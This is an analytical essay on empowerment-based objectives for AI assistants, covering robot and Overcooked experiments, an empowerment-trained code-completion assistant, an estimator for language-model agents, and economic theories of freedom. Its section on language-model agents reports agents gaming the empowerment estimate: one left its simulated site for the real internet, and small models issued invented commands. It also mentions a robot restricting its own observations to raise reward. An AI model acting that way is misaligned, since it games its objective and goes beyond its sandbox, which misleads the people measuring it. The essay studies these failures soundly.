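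$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{x_i^\top y_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_i^\top y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{x_i^\top y_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j^\top y_i}}\right].$$

The left term rewards picking the right future for each situation out of the batch, and the right term rewards picking the right situation for each future. The program applies this objective twice, once with $\phi$ supplying the $x_i$ and once with $\phi'$.

A future that is common everywhere, such as a pot standing on the stove, is poor evidence that it belongs to any particular situation. The best score for a pair therefore depends on how much more likely the future is after this situation than it is in general. At the end of successful training,

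$$\phi^\top\psi(s^+)=\log\frac{P(s^+\mid s,a^R,a^H)}{C_1\,P(s^+)},\qquad \phi'^\top\psi(s^+)=\log\frac{P(s^+\mid s,a^R)}{C_2\,P(s^+)},$$

with constants $C_1$ and $C_2$. Subtracting one from the other removes the unknown $P(s^+)$ and leaves the ratio we wanted, apart from a constant. The robot's reward is the difference $(\phi-\phi')^\top\psi(s^+)$.

For example, suppose soup is cooking in 5% of all sampled futures, in 20% of those that follow the present situation, and in 60% of those that follow it when the person picks up an onion. If we ignore the constants and use base-2 logarithms, the score is $\log_2(0.6/0.05)\approx3.58$ with the person's action and $\log_2(0.2/0.05)=2$ without it. The difference is 1.58 bits, which is the same as $\log_2(0.6/0.2)$.

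The program alternates between collecting experience, updating the networks and improving the robot's policy by reinforcement learning. It needs no forward model and, unlike the method of Du and colleagues, doesn't have to simulate random sequences of actions from every state. But the robot must be able to see what the person does, and it has to learn by trial and error while working with them. Myers and colleagues add that a robot able to restrict its own observations might do so to raise its reward.

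The constants may also cause trouble if they actually vary. True constants would change every reward by the same amount and wouldn't affect which policy is best. But Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, use almost the same estimator and treat these terms as errors that can depend on the situation and the action. The errors disappear only with perfect training and an unlimited number of futures to compare. A robot that maximises the estimate could therefore seek out states where the error is large instead of states where the person has influence.

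### More blocks, and a shared kitchen

Myers and colleagues tested ESR on a version of the grid with 2, 5, 7 or 10 heavy blocks. With two blocks, ESR eventually earned about as much reward as AvE, the variance-based method of Du and colleagues, though it learned more slowly. With more blocks, ESR earned considerably more than AvE, which did worse than a robot that moved at random. A goal-inference robot with access to a model of the world and a robot that inferred the person's reward from behaviour both did well only on the easiest version.

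Two further tests help explain the gains. A greedy robot, which considered only the person's immediate influence, did far worse than one that also planned for later influence. Performance also fell when the networks' inputs left out the robot's own action, especially with many blocks, perhaps because the networks then had to treat the robot's behaviour as noise.

They then used Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare and serve dishes in an awkwardly shaped kitchen. A program trained to imitate recorded play played the part of the human cook. The table gives average scores.

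| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR did best in all three kitchens, but the random assistant is a more informative comparison than the other trained ones. In Cramped Room, both of the other trained assistants scored lower than the random one. ESR beat the random assistant by 32% there, 21% in Asymmetric Advantages and 40% in Coordination Ring. Reward inference barely beat random actions in Asymmetric Advantages and did worse than them in the other two kitchens. Because it was such a weak baseline, we can't tell from these results how ESR would compare with goal inference that works well.

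In Coordination Ring, the assistant waited for the other cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one itself, even though another pot was nearly full. Filling the nearly full pot might have produced a dish sooner, but following the other cook's lead makes that cook's choice of pot matter more. This is the kind of deference one hopes the objective will produce, though it is a single example.

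No real people took part in any of these experiments. The experimenters chose how the simulated partners in the grid pursued their goals, and the imitating cook's behaviour was as varied as the recordings. Effective empowerment depends on this variety, so a real person with strong habits could give the assistant much less to learn from.

### Writing what the programmer would have written anyway

An assistant can use the fact that predictable actions carry no information by performing those actions for the person. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to programming. A language model suggests how to continue the code, and the programmer accepts or rejects the suggestion and then writes more. If the assistant suggests too much, it makes decisions for the programmer, who then has to check or delete its guesses.

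Their method, called Empower, prepares the training examples as follows:

1. Take a finished program and cut it off at a random point.
2. Have a language model estimate the probability of each token (a short piece of text) that comes next in the program.
3. Convert the probabilities into surprise, $-\log_2 p$, and add them up token by token.
4. Keep the longest continuation whose total surprise stays below a threshold $\eta$, and train the assistant to write it.

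In symbols, with $\ell_{1:n}$ for the code before the cut and $\hat\pi$ for the estimating model, the length of the continuation is

$$i^*=\arg\max_i\{\,i:\;-\log_2\hat\pi(\ell_{n+1:n+i}\mid\ell_{1:n})<\eta\,\}.$$

The estimating model is the assistant as it was before training, and it receives the code but not the problem the code is meant to solve.

Say the cut leaves this code:

```python
scores = [int(x) for x in input().split()]
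for i in range(
```

The original program goes on to loop over the scores and test whether each one is above 50. With invented but plausible probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| Next piece of code | Probability | Surprise (bits) | Total so far (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `len(` | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| `scores` | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| `)):` | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| new line and indent | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
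| `if` | 0.40 | 1.32 | 1.42 |
| `scores[i]` | 0.90 | 0.15 | 1.58 |
| `> 50` | 0.05 | 4.32 | 5.90 |

At a threshold of 0.32 bits, the training example ends with the new line, and the programmer decides what the loop should do. At a threshold of 4 bits, the example also includes `if scores[i]` and stops just before the cut-off of 50.

Ellis and colleagues used a threshold of 0.32 bits in simulation and 4 bits in the study with people. A limit of 0.32 bits allows a continuation only if its probability as a whole is above 80%, while a limit of 4 bits allows any continuation with a probability above about 6%. The assistant that people used was therefore allowed to make some decisions for them, as long as its guesses were good.

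### How the rule relates to empowerment

Ellis and colleagues start from the effective empowerment of the programmer's next piece of text, $a^H$, with $\gamma=0$, so that only the immediate future counts. They then apply the entropy bound and estimate the entropy from a single example:

$$I(a^H;\ell^+\mid\ell)\;\le\;H(a^H\mid\ell)\;\approx\;-\log_2\hat\pi(a^H\mid\ell).$$

Here $\ell$ is the code so far and $\ell^+$ is the later code. If the model assigns a high probability to the next piece of text, the programmer would have little influence by writing it, so the assistant can write it for them.

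This argument assumes that a language model's probabilities match the programmer's, but an experienced programmer with an unusual style may write code that is routine for them and improbable under the model. It also assumes that one example is enough to estimate an average. If a programmer takes one option 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the entropy is 0.47 bits, but the estimate is either 0.15 or 3.32 bits, depending on which one they wrote. The rule can therefore continue past a real decision if the original program took the most common option.

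Replacing influence with entropy causes a different problem. The later code contains what the programmer just typed, so with $\gamma=0$ the bound is exact and every unpredictable keystroke counts as influence. Choosing a variable name then counts as much as choosing an algorithm if both are equally hard to predict.

Finally, the training doesn't calculate how much influence the programmer will have later. The rule removes steps that would have scored low on influence, in the hope that the remaining ones score high. One could also arrive at this rule from the simpler idea that an assistant should suggest only what it is confident about. The experiments test the rule for when to stop, and their results would support it equally well without the idea of empowerment.

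### Tests with a simulated programmer

Ellis and colleagues trained three assistants on a language model's solutions to 4,138 competitive programming questions. Not all of the solutions were correct. In the tests, a larger language model played the programmer and could write up to ten tokens at a time. It worked through 554 problems from LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated collection of programming problems.

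The main measure was Pass@1, the percentage of problems for which the finished program passed every test. The table compares Empower with three alternatives: the same assistant fine-tuned on the next 20 tokens, the untrained assistant, and the untrained assistant with its suggestions cut off after 10 tokens.

| Programmer | Assistant | Empower | Fine-tuned, 20 tokens | Untrained | Untrained, 10 tokens |
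|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8 | 8.6 | 9.2 | 9.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0 | 8.8 | 8.6 | 6.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8 | 16.7 | 18.3 | 19.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2 | 9.7 | 17.0 | 15.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9 | 14.5 | 16.1 | 17.4 |

Ellis and colleagues report an average improvement of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline, a figure that is hard to derive from their detailed results. Averaged over the three assistants, the improvement over fine-tuning on 20 tokens is 117% with Gemma as the programmer and 98% with Llama. The only row close to 192% is the Llama assistant with the Llama programmer, at 191%. The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* no longer gives the figure.

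The fine-tuned baseline is also weak. With Llama as the programmer, fine-tuning on the next 20 tokens made all three assistants worse than leaving them untrained. Empower's lead over the better of the two untrained versions ranges from 10% to 175%, and the smallest lead (21.8 against 19.8) is within the margin of error. Empower still came first in every row, so the effect looks real, but it depends heavily on the models used.

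These results don't include the simulated programmer working alone, so we can't tell how much any of the assistants helped, or whether some of the weaker ones did harm.

Empower's success in these simulations seems to depend on where its suggestions stop, not just on how short they are. When the Llama programmer worked with the untrained Llama assistant limited to ten tokens, it accepted 54% of the suggestions but solved only 15.6% of the problems. With Empower, it accepted 32% and solved 28.2%. With an assistant trained to stop at random points, after 1 to 30 tokens, it solved 11.2%.

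Ellis and colleagues also used a discounted pass rate, which takes account of the programmer's effort. It gives each correct program a value of $0.999^{\,0.1\times\text{tokens read}+0.5\times\text{tokens written}}$ and each incorrect one 0. A correct program for which the programmer read 300 tokens of suggestions and wrote 200 tokens would count as 0.88. Empower came first on this measure too in all six combinations.

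### The study with 18 programmers

In the user study, each participant got one of two short Python problems. They worked on it for 25 minutes without help, then started it over with each of two assistants, spending 15 minutes with each. One assistant was Llama-3.1-8B trained with Empower. The other was the untrained model limited to 20 tokens per suggestion, the baseline that people in a pilot study had liked best. The order was random, and neither the participants nor the researcher running the session knew which assistant was which.

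| | Empower | Untrained, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would most enjoy using it | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

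Of the 18 participants, 14 preferred Empower. The reported p-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give 0.031. The difference in relevance was not significant (p = 0.24). Empower's acceptance rate was 31% higher, with a reported p-value of 0.0002. A test that treats all of the nearly 10,000 suggestions as independent gives roughly that value, but they came from only 18 people, so the real uncertainty is greater.

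Empower's suggestions were accepted at a higher rate, but it made 38% fewer of them than the untrained assistant. Based on these averages, each participant accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and about 21 from the untrained assistant, whose suggestions were almost twice as long. Participants preferred Empower, even though the untrained assistant contributed more than twice as much text to their programs if the accepted suggestions were of typical length.

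The study can't rule out that length alone explains that preference, because no participant used an untrained assistant whose suggestions were as short and as rare as Empower's. Length could also explain the difference in deletions. Empower's suggestions were 47% shorter, but people deleted only 26% fewer characters per accepted suggestion, so they may have deleted a larger share of what they accepted. The simulations are better evidence that the stopping point matters, but they used a language model as the programmer and a much stricter threshold.

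Ellis and colleagues describe recordings in which the untrained assistant often made wrong assumptions about what the user intended. They believe people were less frustrated with an assistant that completed only the obvious parts. This is plausible and fits with the reports of 17 of the 18 participants, who said they had to delete more of the other assistant's work. But the results cover only people's preferences and edits, not whether they solved more problems or finished sooner. Both problems were also small exercises, with none of the design decisions that come up in a large program.

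### Measuring the influence of language models themselves

Song and colleagues applied effective empowerment to language-model agents, programs in which a language model acts over many steps, for example by browsing websites. The quantity might show how capable an agent is without a separate test for every skill. Their estimator, EELMA, converts descriptions and actions into numerical representations and applies the contrastive method, comparing scores with and without the agent's action.

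These experiments provide the most direct check on the estimator, EELMA. In small text-based puzzles, where Song and colleagues could calculate the true values, the estimates ranked states in nearly the same order as those values (rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94). When they described the same grid positions in different ways, EELMA's typical error was 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 bits for simple counting, because counting treated each description as a new state.

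Weakening the agents lowered their effective empowerment. On the grid, it dropped from 0.19 to 0.01 bits when the agent no longer reasoned in writing before acting. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, it rose from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits when the agent could remember its last three steps. As the puzzles became more complicated, effective empowerment also fell further below the capacity, meaning that the agents made less use of the options they still had.

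The results on more realistic tasks are mixed. In WebArena, a set of simulated websites, effective empowerment rose with average reward in three of the four areas, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. The fourth area, online shopping, showed no such relationship, possibly because those tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site. When Song and colleagues pooled all the WebArena comparisons, the correlation was only 0.39, though measures based on how varied an agent's behaviour was reached at most 0.16.

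Two of the failures matter for assistants too:

- One model scored high on the Reddit tasks although it performed badly. In 40% of its attempts it had left the simulated site for the real internet, where its actions led to many different pages that had nothing to do with the task.
- In a customer-service test about retail orders, the smallest models scored highest. They invented invalid commands and got a different error message for each one. The estimator registered this as influence over what happened next.

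An assistant that maximised a person's score on such an estimate would have a reason to favour the same things. Someone who keeps typing wrong commands and getting different error messages scores higher than someone who uses the right command every time.

The estimate may be more useful for spotting important moments. Song and colleagues changed a shopping site so that an agent had to find a username and password before it could use the administrator's pages. In the 182 attempts where the agent logged in, typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average and typing invalid ones scored −0.09. A monitor could use such a jump to notice that an agent has gained access to something, without needing a list of everything worth guarding. But true mutual information can't be negative, so the score of −0.09 gives an idea of how far off the estimates can be.

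### Returning to what a person could do

More recent research uses effective empowerment as a step towards the capacity rather than a replacement for it. Ji and colleagues compare an agent to a hiker. A hiker who climbs to a peak and stays there has high potential empowerment, while one who sets off from the peak along one of many trails has high effective empowerment. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) describes potential empowerment as a measure of how good a state is, and effective empowerment as a measure of how good a set of policies is from that state.

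The method works with skills, which are complete ways of behaving that respond to what happens along the way. From a given starting state, an agent learns a set of skills that lead to futures as easy to tell apart as possible. The effective empowerment of that set is the mutual information between a randomly chosen skill and the future it leads to. The potential empowerment of the starting state is the largest value that any set of skills could reach, and the agent can use an estimate of it as a reward for going to that state. In one of the small worlds Ji and colleagues tested, an agent fetched a key that opened extra areas and then went to the middle of the room, from which it could reach the most distinguishable futures.

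*Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) estimates a skill-based quantity from recorded behaviour, so the agent doesn't have to experiment. It uses mutual information between the recorded actions and later states, the kind of measure Myers and colleagues maximise, only as a baseline.

Skills that are easy to tell apart are not necessarily useful. Ji and colleagues give an example in which one state leads reliably to either of two places and another leads less reliably to any of three. The first has more potential empowerment, but the second is better for an agent that doesn't yet know which places will be rewarding. The problem can be much worse in a continuous world, where an agent may have any number of perfectly distinguishable skills that all end within a millimetre of each other. Its empowerment is then very large, but its choice of skill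 makes almost no difference to any smoothly varying reward.

These methods are for agents that seek their own empowerment. An assistant that used them for a person would no longer depend on the person's habits, so it would have a reason to clear the path of someone who always goes west. But it would have to learn skills that the person can carry out. Training favours whatever behaviour leads to the most distinguishable futures, which could include sequences of precise movements that no human could manage.

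## Whether the method avoids a model of human goals

Before an assistant can measure a person's empowerment, it needs to know what that person can do. Its designers usually add that it doesn't need to know what the person wants. Du and colleagues write that their agents learn to help without "any information or prior assumptions about the human's goals or intentions", and *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* makes much the same claim for its coding assistant. The reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

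1. More control over the world helps a person with almost any goal.
2. An assistant can measure a person's control without knowing their goal.
3. So an assistant can help by raising the person's control, without a model of their goals.

A model of goals can be an estimate of what a particular person wants, inferred from their behaviour, or an assumption about what people in general are likely to want. Calculating channel capacity clearly requires no estimate of an individual's goal, but it is less clear that an assistant can do without the general assumption.

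### Does more control help with almost any goal?

The first premise is well supported when the assistant adds options and removes none. Someone who can use doors B and C can do everything that someone with only door B can, so opening C doesn't make any goal unreachable.

Even then, people have to choose well among their options. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, considers the case where chance picks from the available options. Adding an option of below-average value could then leave the person worse off. A noisily rational person also chooses partly by chance. With $\beta=1$ and a single option worth 1, they get 1. Adding a worthless option lowers their average to 0.73, because they sometimes choose it by mistake. With seven worthless options, the average falls to 0.28.

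More often, an assistant has to give up one set of options to provide another. Suppose a robot has time to open only one of two doors. The first leads to eight rooms (3 bits of empowerment), and the second leads to two rooms (1 bit), one of which is a pharmacy. A robot that maximises empowerment opens the first door. The table gives the chance that each door leads to the room the person wants, assuming the nine rooms other than the pharmacy are equally likely to be that room.

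| Probability that the person wants the pharmacy | Door to eight rooms | Door to two rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (all ten rooms equally likely) | 80% | 20% |
| 50% | 44% | 56% |
| 90% | 9% | 91% |

The doors are equally good when the pharmacy has a probability of 7/16, or about 44%. So the robot makes the right choice here even if the goals aren't all equally likely, as long as they aren't too concentrated behind the smaller door.

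But empowerment ranks every possible pair of doors correctly only if the goals are equally likely. Consider two doors that each lead to a single room. Both give 0 bits, so the robot ranks them equally, which is correct only if the person is as likely to want one room as the other. In a deterministic world where a person wants exactly one of $N$ equally likely outcomes and can reach $K$ of them, the chance of success is $K/N$. Empowerment is $\log_2K$, which also increases with $K$, so it ranks situations in the same order as the chance of success.

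The size of the advantage also depends on what people want. If each room has an independent random value between 0 and 1, and the person goes to the best one they can reach, the larger door gives them 0.89 on average and the smaller one 0.67. This gap is much smaller than the one between 80% and 20%, because people who can't have their favourite room can usually find another they like.

Assuming that all goals are equally likely doesn't justify every choice an empowerment maximiser makes, either. Suppose a person wants to reach one of 16 rooms, and each is equally likely to be their goal. One door always leads to four of the rooms, and another leads either to all 16 or to only one, with equal probability. Both doors give 2 bits of empowerment on average, so a robot that maximises expected empowerment is indifferent between them. The person would reach their goal 25% of the time through the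 first door and 53% of the time through the second. The robot is more cautious than the assumption warrants because it averages the logarithm of the number of reachable rooms, rather than the number itself.

### A theorem about average reward

The most direct support for the first premise is a theorem in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, which Myers and colleagues believe to be the first formal link between maximising empowerment and maximising reward. It concerns effective empowerment, $\mathcal{E}_\gamma$, and the average reward $\mathcal{J}_\gamma$ that the person obtains while working with the robot:

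$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_\gamma(\pi_H,\pi_R)}\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathcal{J}_\gamma(\pi_H,\pi_R).$$

Here $e$ is about 2.718, and the rewards are scaled so that $\mathcal{J}_\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. Rearranging the formula gives a lower bound of $(e/\beta)\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_\gamma}$ on the person's average reward, so high effective empowerment guarantees a certain amount of reward. The same effective empowerment guarantees less reward for a more rational person, because $\beta$ is larger.

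Myers and colleagues make four assumptions:

- **Evenly distributed rewards.** Each possible reward function divides a fixed total among the states, and every way of dividing it is equally likely. With three states, this is like picking a point at random from a triangle whose corners each stand for putting the whole reward in one state.
- **Reachable states.** For some behaviour of the person and the robot, every state has a positive probability of occurring.
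- **A long horizon.** The discount factor $\gamma$ has to be close enough to 1. The theorem doesn't specify how close, and the standard setting in the grid experiments was 0.9.
- **Noisy rationality.** The person follows the Boltzmann model, which is also the usual assumption in goal inference.

The assumption about rewards is an assumption about goals. In the appendix, Myers and colleagues call it a prior, meaning a belief held before seeing any evidence: "our prior over the human's reward function is uniform with zero mean". They add that the argument also works for some other priors, but a general prior needs a correction term to favour the states that are more likely to be rewarding. In the ten-room example, their assumption makes each room the best one for the person 10% of the time, as in the top row of the table. A robot that knew about the pharmacy would need the correction term,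 which requires a model of what people want.

The spread of rewards could describe uncertainty about one person, the range of things one person might try to do, or a population of people with different aims. Assuming an even spread makes a substantial claim in each case. For a population, it would mean that as many people want to go to the broom cupboard as to the pharmacy.

The proof has two main steps:

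1. If the horizon is long enough, the effect of any single action fades. The person's present action then carries information about the distant future only because it reveals their goal, which continues to guide what they do. It can't carry more information about that future than it does about the reward.
2. The actions of a noisily rational person reveal their reward only if some actions are better for them than others. In that case the person usually takes the better ones, so revealing a goal goes together with earning reward.

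Although the method is meant to bypass goals, the proof connects empowerment to reward through how much the person's behaviour reveals about their goal. Goal inference uses the same information. The robot doesn't have to decode this information, but in this proof empowerment tracks reward because the person's behaviour contains it.

Step 1 also limits where the theorem applies, because it requires that the consequences of an action eventually wear off. Some consequences are permanent if the person can die or break something irreplaceable, and good help matters a great deal in those cases.

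The published version of step 2 is also too strong. Suppose a person with $\beta=1$ chooses between two actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and each is equally likely to be the better one. They choose correctly 73% of the time, so their expected reward is 0.73. Their choice reveals 0.111 nats about the goal (a nat is about 1.44 bits), but the inequality in the proof would allow at most $(0.73/e)^2\approx0.072$ nats. A weaker limit holds for a single choice: the information is at most $\beta$ times the reward gained over choosing at random, which is 0.23 in this example. So revealing a goal still implies some gain in reward, but the exact formula probably needs revising.

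Even with a corrected formula, the theorem would support a narrower premise than the argument's, namely that more control helps on average if goals are spread evenly over the states, people pursue their goals reasonably well and mistakes aren't permanent.

### What the assistant still has to model

The second premise is that an assistant can measure a person's control without knowing the person's goal. The formula for channel capacity contains no goal, but someone has to supply all its inputs.

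| What the designer specifies | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| What the person can do | A robot that wrongly assumes a wheelchair user can climb stairs will unlock the stairwell and leave the lift alone |
| What the person perceives | If the model of their senses leaves out smell, a gas leak makes no difference until it affects something else |
| How the person and others behave | A robot that expects sudden movements will keep out of reach when the person needs it nearby |
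| Which differences between outcomes count | A robot that counts only positions will ignore a broken telephone |
| How far ahead to look | A robot with a short horizon will treat a fishing quota purely as a loss of options |

Salge and Polani give a similar example for the horizon. Laws such as environmental regulations restrict what people may do in the short term to prevent damage in the long term. A robot would need a vastly longer horizon to take that benefit into account, so they consider human empowerment best suited to avoiding obstruction and immediate harm. The horizon determines how present freedom is weighed against later freedom, and people disagree about how to weigh them.

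Predicting how people behave tends to require assumptions about their goals. The channel capacity that defines empowerment doesn't depend on how the person chooses, but an assistant often has to predict the person's actions up to the point where it measures their empowerment. This is why the game companion needed a rule about trusting the player. Methods based on effective empowerment depend by definition on the person's behaviour, which depends on their goals.

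The coding assistant from Ellis and colleagues is the clearest case, because it relies on a language model's predictions of what a programmer will write. The model can predict that a loop will run over the whole list only because it has learned what programmers usually do, which reflects what they usually want. The assistant therefore relies on a detailed model of people's likely next steps, although it doesn't infer the purpose of the program. Ellis and colleagues note that real-world code may require a more robust estimate, since they tested only competitive programming problems.

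### Choosing sensors as a value judgement

The choice of sensors determines which effects count towards empowerment. Salge and Polani treat this choice as a parameter that earlier work had discussed only briefly. In their example, empowerment measures only mobility for an agent that senses only its position, but may also include the range of views within reach for an agent that can see.

The same physical situation can get very different empowerment scores depending on how the person's senses are modelled. Suppose a person stands in a large, empty hall and can move in four directions or stay put. If the modelled senses register coordinates, the person has 2.32 bits of empowerment. In the dungeon game, the player's sensors instead registered what was on the surrounding squares relative to the player. With such sensors, all positions in the middle of the hall look the same, so the person has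 0 bits. An assistant using this second model would prefer to have the person near walls and objects.

A finer description can also reverse the choice between the two doors. Suppose the model distinguishes 12 counters inside the pharmacy and treats every other room as a single place. The smaller door now leads to 13 outcomes, or 3.70 bits, so the robot opens it instead of the door to the eight rooms. The building and the person haven't changed, but the designer has in effect given the pharmacy 12 times the weight of any other room.

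Modelling a person's senses accurately does not spare the designer from making value judgements, because people can distinguish an enormous number of states, most of which don't matter to them. A television with 100 channels gives 6.64 bits of empowerment, while a telephone that can only call an ambulance gives 1 bit. A robot that has time to repair only one of them will repair the television, even if its model of human sight and hearing is perfect. To make it repair the telephone, the designer has to treat the channels as less distinct than they look.

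Salge and Polani accept that some selection of sensors is necessary. They suggest that evolution may have rid animals of sensors that register irrelevant states, but a robot usually has more sensors than it needs. They propose selecting mainly those associated with "capabilities worth preserving". They also write that the choice of human sensors greatly affects which of a person's abilities the robot will protect. Deciding which abilities are worth protecting is a judgement about what people have reason to want, so it is a coarse model of goals in the general sense.

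### Counting options in economics

Economists have studied a closely related question: when does one set of options give a person more freedom than another? Pattanaik and Xu (1990) approached it by writing down conditions that a ranking by freedom might satisfy and working out which rankings satisfy them all. Economists call such a set of options a menu. As Foster presents them, the conditions are:

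- **Anonymity.** All menus with just one option offer the same freedom.
- **Strict monotonicity.** A menu with two options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
- **Independence.** Take two menus and an option that is in neither. Menu $A$ offers at least as much freedom as menu $B$ if and only if this is still true after we add the option to both.

Their theorem is that a reflexive and transitive ranking of the menus drawn from a finite set satisfies all three conditions if and only if

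$$A\succeq B\iff |A|\ge|B|,$$

where $|A|$ is the number of options in $A$. So the only such ranking is by the number of options.

A menu with only tea and a menu with only coffee offer equal freedom. Adding juice to both keeps them equal, so tea and juice offer as much freedom as coffee and juice. If we continue in this way, we find that all menus of the same size offer equal freedom. A larger menu contains menus of every smaller size, so it offers more freedom than any smaller menu.

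In a deterministic world, empowerment ranks situations by the number of outcomes a person can bring about, so it satisfies all three conditions when they are applied to outcomes instead of options. Pattanaik and Xu had reservations about simply counting options, which they call the "naive principle".

Foster shows that counting follows mainly from anonymity. He weakens the other two conditions until they are hard to dispute. Adding an option to a one-option menu must not reduce freedom, and adding the same new option to two menus must not upset their ranking. Together with anonymity, these conditions still allow only rankings that count options up to some limit and ignore any beyond it. (If the limit is one, all menus rank equally.) A designer who puts no information about people's wants into the measure imposes anonymity, because the measure then treats all options as interchangeable.

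Amartya Sen objects that simply counting options ignores their worth, so that three dreadful jobs give a person as much freedom as three excellent ones. He proposes looking instead at capabilities, which Foster describes as people's real freedoms to achieve what they "value and have reason to value". This deals with the television and the telephone, but it requires deciding what is valuable. Foster thinks counting is reasonable if we know nothing about the quality of the options, but hard to defend if we know something. An assistant that works among people usually does know something. For example, it can know without observing anyone that more people look for pharmacies than for broom cupboards.

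We can compare menus without weighing different tastes against each other. We could say that $A$ offers at least as much freedom as $B$ only if people of every taste would like something in $A$ at least as much as their favourite thing in $B$. Foster calls this effective freedom. If we allow every possible taste, however, $A$ offers at least as much freedom as $B$ only if it contains everything in $B$. Under this ranking, opening an additional door increases freedom, but we can't compare the door to eight rooms with the door to two.

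To compare menus when neither contains the other, we have to weigh the possible tastes. Kenneth Arrow proposed assigning a probability to each taste and averaging the value of the menu's best option across them. Foster notes that if every possible taste is equally likely, this can reduce to counting the options, as Pattanaik and Xu do. An assistant with no view about people's tastes can therefore compare two menus only when one contains the other. If it compares all menus by counting, it acts as if it considered all tastes equally likely.

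### Flexibility as uncertainty about taste

*A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) leads to the same point from the opposite direction. It studies people who choose a menu now and an option from it later. Someone may prefer a menu of fish and steak to either dish alone because they don't know which they will want.

Suppose there are finitely many options and the person can rank all menus consistently. Kreps's theorem needs two further conditions. A menu must be at least as good as any part of it. And if adding some options to a menu brings no improvement, adding them must still bring none after the menu has grown in other ways. These conditions hold if and only if there are a finite set of possible future tastes $s$ and values $u(a,s)$ such that

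$$A\succeq B\iff\sum_s\max_{a\in A}u(a,s)\;\ge\;\sum_s\max_{b\in B}u(b,s).$$

A person who values flexibility in this way behaves as if they were unsure what they will want later and expected to pick the best option once they knew.

Counting satisfies both conditions, so it can be reproduced by a set of tastes. The set has one taste for each option, which gives that option a value of 1 and every other option 0. The sum for a menu then equals the number of options in it. A robot that ranks situations by counting outcomes therefore acts exactly as if the person will want a single outcome, with every outcome given equal weight.

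The robot need not contain a list of tastes, and its designer need not believe in one. The description isn't unique either, because standard models of this kind can't separate tastes from beliefs about how likely they are, as Sadowski (2013) points out in *Contingent preference for flexibility*. In the two-door example, if the pharmacy has a probability of 50%, it is nine times as likely to be the goal as any other room. The doors rank the same way if all ten rooms are equally likely but reaching the pharmacy matters nine times as much. Counting assumes that probability multiplied by importance is the same for every outcome.

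Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, remove some of the ambiguity by considering a richer set of choices. In their models, behaviour determines a unique set of possible future preferences, and people may want to commit themselves by giving up options. But the weights on those preferences still combine probability and importance, so a designer can't avoid the assumption by saying that it concerns only one of them.

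Economists also disagree about whether to replace preferences with opportunities. Critics of standard welfare economics argue that people's choices are an unreliable guide to what is good for them, and that economists should judge policies by the opportunities they give people. Roberto Fumagalli accepts that the preference-based approach has serious problems, but argues that opportunities are no more reliable or informative as a basis for judging policies. The results on counting suggest one reason, which is that when two sets of opportunities each contain something the other lacks, comparing them requires some view of what the opportunities are worth.

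### Replies in defence of the method

Defenders of empowerment can accept that it involves a prior over goals but argue that a weak prior does less harm than a confident mistake. If all ten rooms are equally likely but a robot treats the pharmacy as certain, it opens the smaller door, and the person's chance of success falls from 80% to 20%. If the pharmacy has a probability of 50% and a robot ignores this, the chance falls only from 56% to 44%. Robots that infer goals from a wrong list make confident mistakes, and the experiments with blocks showed how much harm these can do.

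Those experiments favoured a weak prior, though, because Du and colleagues placed the goals at random, which made it roughly correct to treat all squares alike. When people's goals are concentrated, ignoring this can be worse than making a confident mistake about them. If the pharmacy is 90% likely to be the goal, opening the larger door reduces the person's chance of success from 91% to 9%.

The weak prior is also more defensible before the robot has seen the person do anything than afterwards. Suppose all ten rooms seem equally likely, and the person then takes out a prescription. If they are more than seven times as likely to do this when they want the pharmacy as when they want another room, the smaller door becomes the better choice. A robot that maximises channel capacity still opens the larger door because it never updates the prior, which is its main disadvantage.

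Effective empowerment responds to behaviour but doesn't solve this problem. Suppose that people go to the room they want if it is open and stay put otherwise, and that they want the pharmacy with 90% probability. The larger door gives 0.70 bits of effective empowerment and the smaller one 0.52. The robot still opens the larger door, because many rare destinations carry more information than one popular one.

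Another reply is that a model of a person's body is easier to obtain than a model of their desires. Engineers can measure the width of a wheelchair, and most people sense and move in similar ways. These facts change slowly, and a robot can reuse the same model in many situations, as Salge and Polani point out.

This is probably the best practical argument for the method, and it works well for blocks, doors and obstacles. It works less well when what a person can do depends on what they know. Someone who doesn't know the code to a door can't open it, and someone who has never used a spreadsheet can't do much with one. A model of these abilities has to include knowledge and skill, which can be as hard to observe as desires. Measurements of the body also can't determine which differences between outcomes should count.

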